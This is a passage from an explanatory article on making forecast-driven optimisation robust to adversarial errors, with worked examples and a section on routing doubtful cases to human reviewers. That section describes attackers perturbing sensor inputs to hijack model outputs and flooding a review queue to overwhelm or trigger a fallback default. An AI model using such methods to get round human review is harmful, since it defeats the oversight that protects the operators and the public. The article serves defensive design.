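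If the forecast error is within $\lambda$, the true cost of the solver's plan $x$ is at most $c'\cdot x+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_*$, and no other plan has a lower upper bound. In the example, the true prices differ from the forecasts by much more than 1 euro, so this guarantee doesn't apply, although splitting the job still helped. Caunhye and colleagues also prove that their training loss is at most $2\lambda\lVert x\rVert_*$ when the error is within $\lambda$, where $x$ is now the best robust plan for the true costs. Their proof assumes that the best robust plan is always unique. The loss compares the solver's plan with one that is hedged in the same way but based on the true costs, so the bound doesn't limit the regret against the best plan.

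Their model also treats a perturbed input as an error added directly to the forecast costs, so to choose $\lambda$, a tester has to work out how far the attacker's perturbation budget can move those costs.

In a test on a simulated transport network with 30 links, their method had an average regret of 10.3, compared with 32.5 for ordinary decision-focused training. A third method, which raised each forecast cost to its worst case and then used the ordinary solver, had regrets mostly between 38 and 85. This supports hedging the plan rather than inflating the forecasts. But the errors in the inputs were random, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do. According to the paper's formulas, the simulation also drew the true costs without using each case's own inputs. A model that ignored the inputs would then be accurate and impossible to attack, so the test favors methods that rely less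 on them.

### When nobody knows how wrong the forecast may be

An operator often can't say how large the forecast error could be, especially under attack. If $\lambda$ is too small, the guarantee fails when it matters, and if it is too large, the plan is needlessly expensive. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, look for one plan that does reasonably well at every error size. For an error of up to $\gamma$, they compare the plan's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that any plan could achieve:

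$$A(x,\gamma)=\max_{\lVert c-c'\rVert\le\gamma} c\cdot x\;-\;\min_{z}\max_{\lVert c-c'\rVert\le\gamma} c\cdot z.$$

They then pick the plan with the smallest worst-case gap $A$ across the error sizes considered. The gap can also be measured as a percentage or allowed to grow with the error.

The problem is easy to solve for linear costs like these. The plan's worst-case cost rises linearly with $\gamma$, while the best achievable cost is concave in $\gamma$. The gap between them is therefore largest at either the smallest or the largest error, so the solver only has to check those two.

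Suppose the factory can split its job, the forecasts are again 50.0 and 50.4 euros, and the error could be anything from 0 to 2 euros. The table shows how much more each plan could cost than the best plan for that error size.

| Plan | Extra worst-case cost, no error | Extra worst-case cost, error of up to 2 euros |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 MWh in A | 0 euros | 4.00 euros |
| 5.7 in A, 4.3 in B (best for an error of 2) | 1.71 euros | 0 euros |
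| 7.6 in A, 2.4 in B | 0.94 euros | 0.94 euros |

The method picks the last plan, which is never more than 0.94 euros worse than a plan made with knowledge of the error size. The factory doesn't need to know how likely each error is. The guarantee holds for any error within the range considered, including one caused by an attack. But Kurtz and van Parys don't promise a small gap, and in some problems no single plan does well at every error size. The gap is also measured against the best worst-case cost, so it doesn't limit the regret at the true prices.

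Their experiments used problems with 50 uncertain costs, drawn at random. The ordinary robust plans that best balanced average and worst-case results came from assuming errors so small that no test case fell within the assumed range. The plans did well, but their guarantees covered none of the cases. The new method gave a better balance on the same data. As in the transport test, the experiments did not include an attack on the forecasts.

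Robust optimisation changes the plan and adversarial training changes the forecast, so the two can be combined. Adversarial training could also help with a job that can't be split, where the robust solver makes no difference. Neither of the two 2026 papers tests its method against a decision-targeted attack, so a designer who uses either method should run such an attack on the finished system.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

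All the checks above need somewhere to send the cases they reject. The review threshold in *JevBreak* caught most confident hijacked answers on some systems and very few on others, so a designer should measure how many attacked cases reach the reviewer. A reviewer also needs a source of information that the attacker can't alter. An engineer who sees only the false sensor readings that the program received will probably make the same mistake.

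In the jet-engine study, Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each review takes a maintenance planner half an hour and costs $45. At the measured review rate of 2.7%, a company making 1,000 decisions a day would send 27 to a planner, which would take about 14 hours and cost roughly $1,200. An attacker who altered the sensor readings to set off the time check as often as possible forced 96.1% of decisions into review. At that rate, the company would need about 480 hours of review a day, at a cost of more than $43,000.

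Such an attack is easy to notice because the normal rate is known and the number of cases jumps from 27 to 961. A careful attacker could add fewer cases and stay within the normal variation. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest an alarm on the overall review rate and a limit on the number of cases from each engine, but they tested neither. A limit also leaves some cases unreviewed, so the designer has to choose a default for them in advance. A flood siren should probably sound if nobody can check a doubtful forecast in time, whereas an insurer can usually hold a payment until somebody is free. An attacker who knows the default can overload the queue to trigger it, so the town must be able to tolerate false sirens and the insurer late payments.
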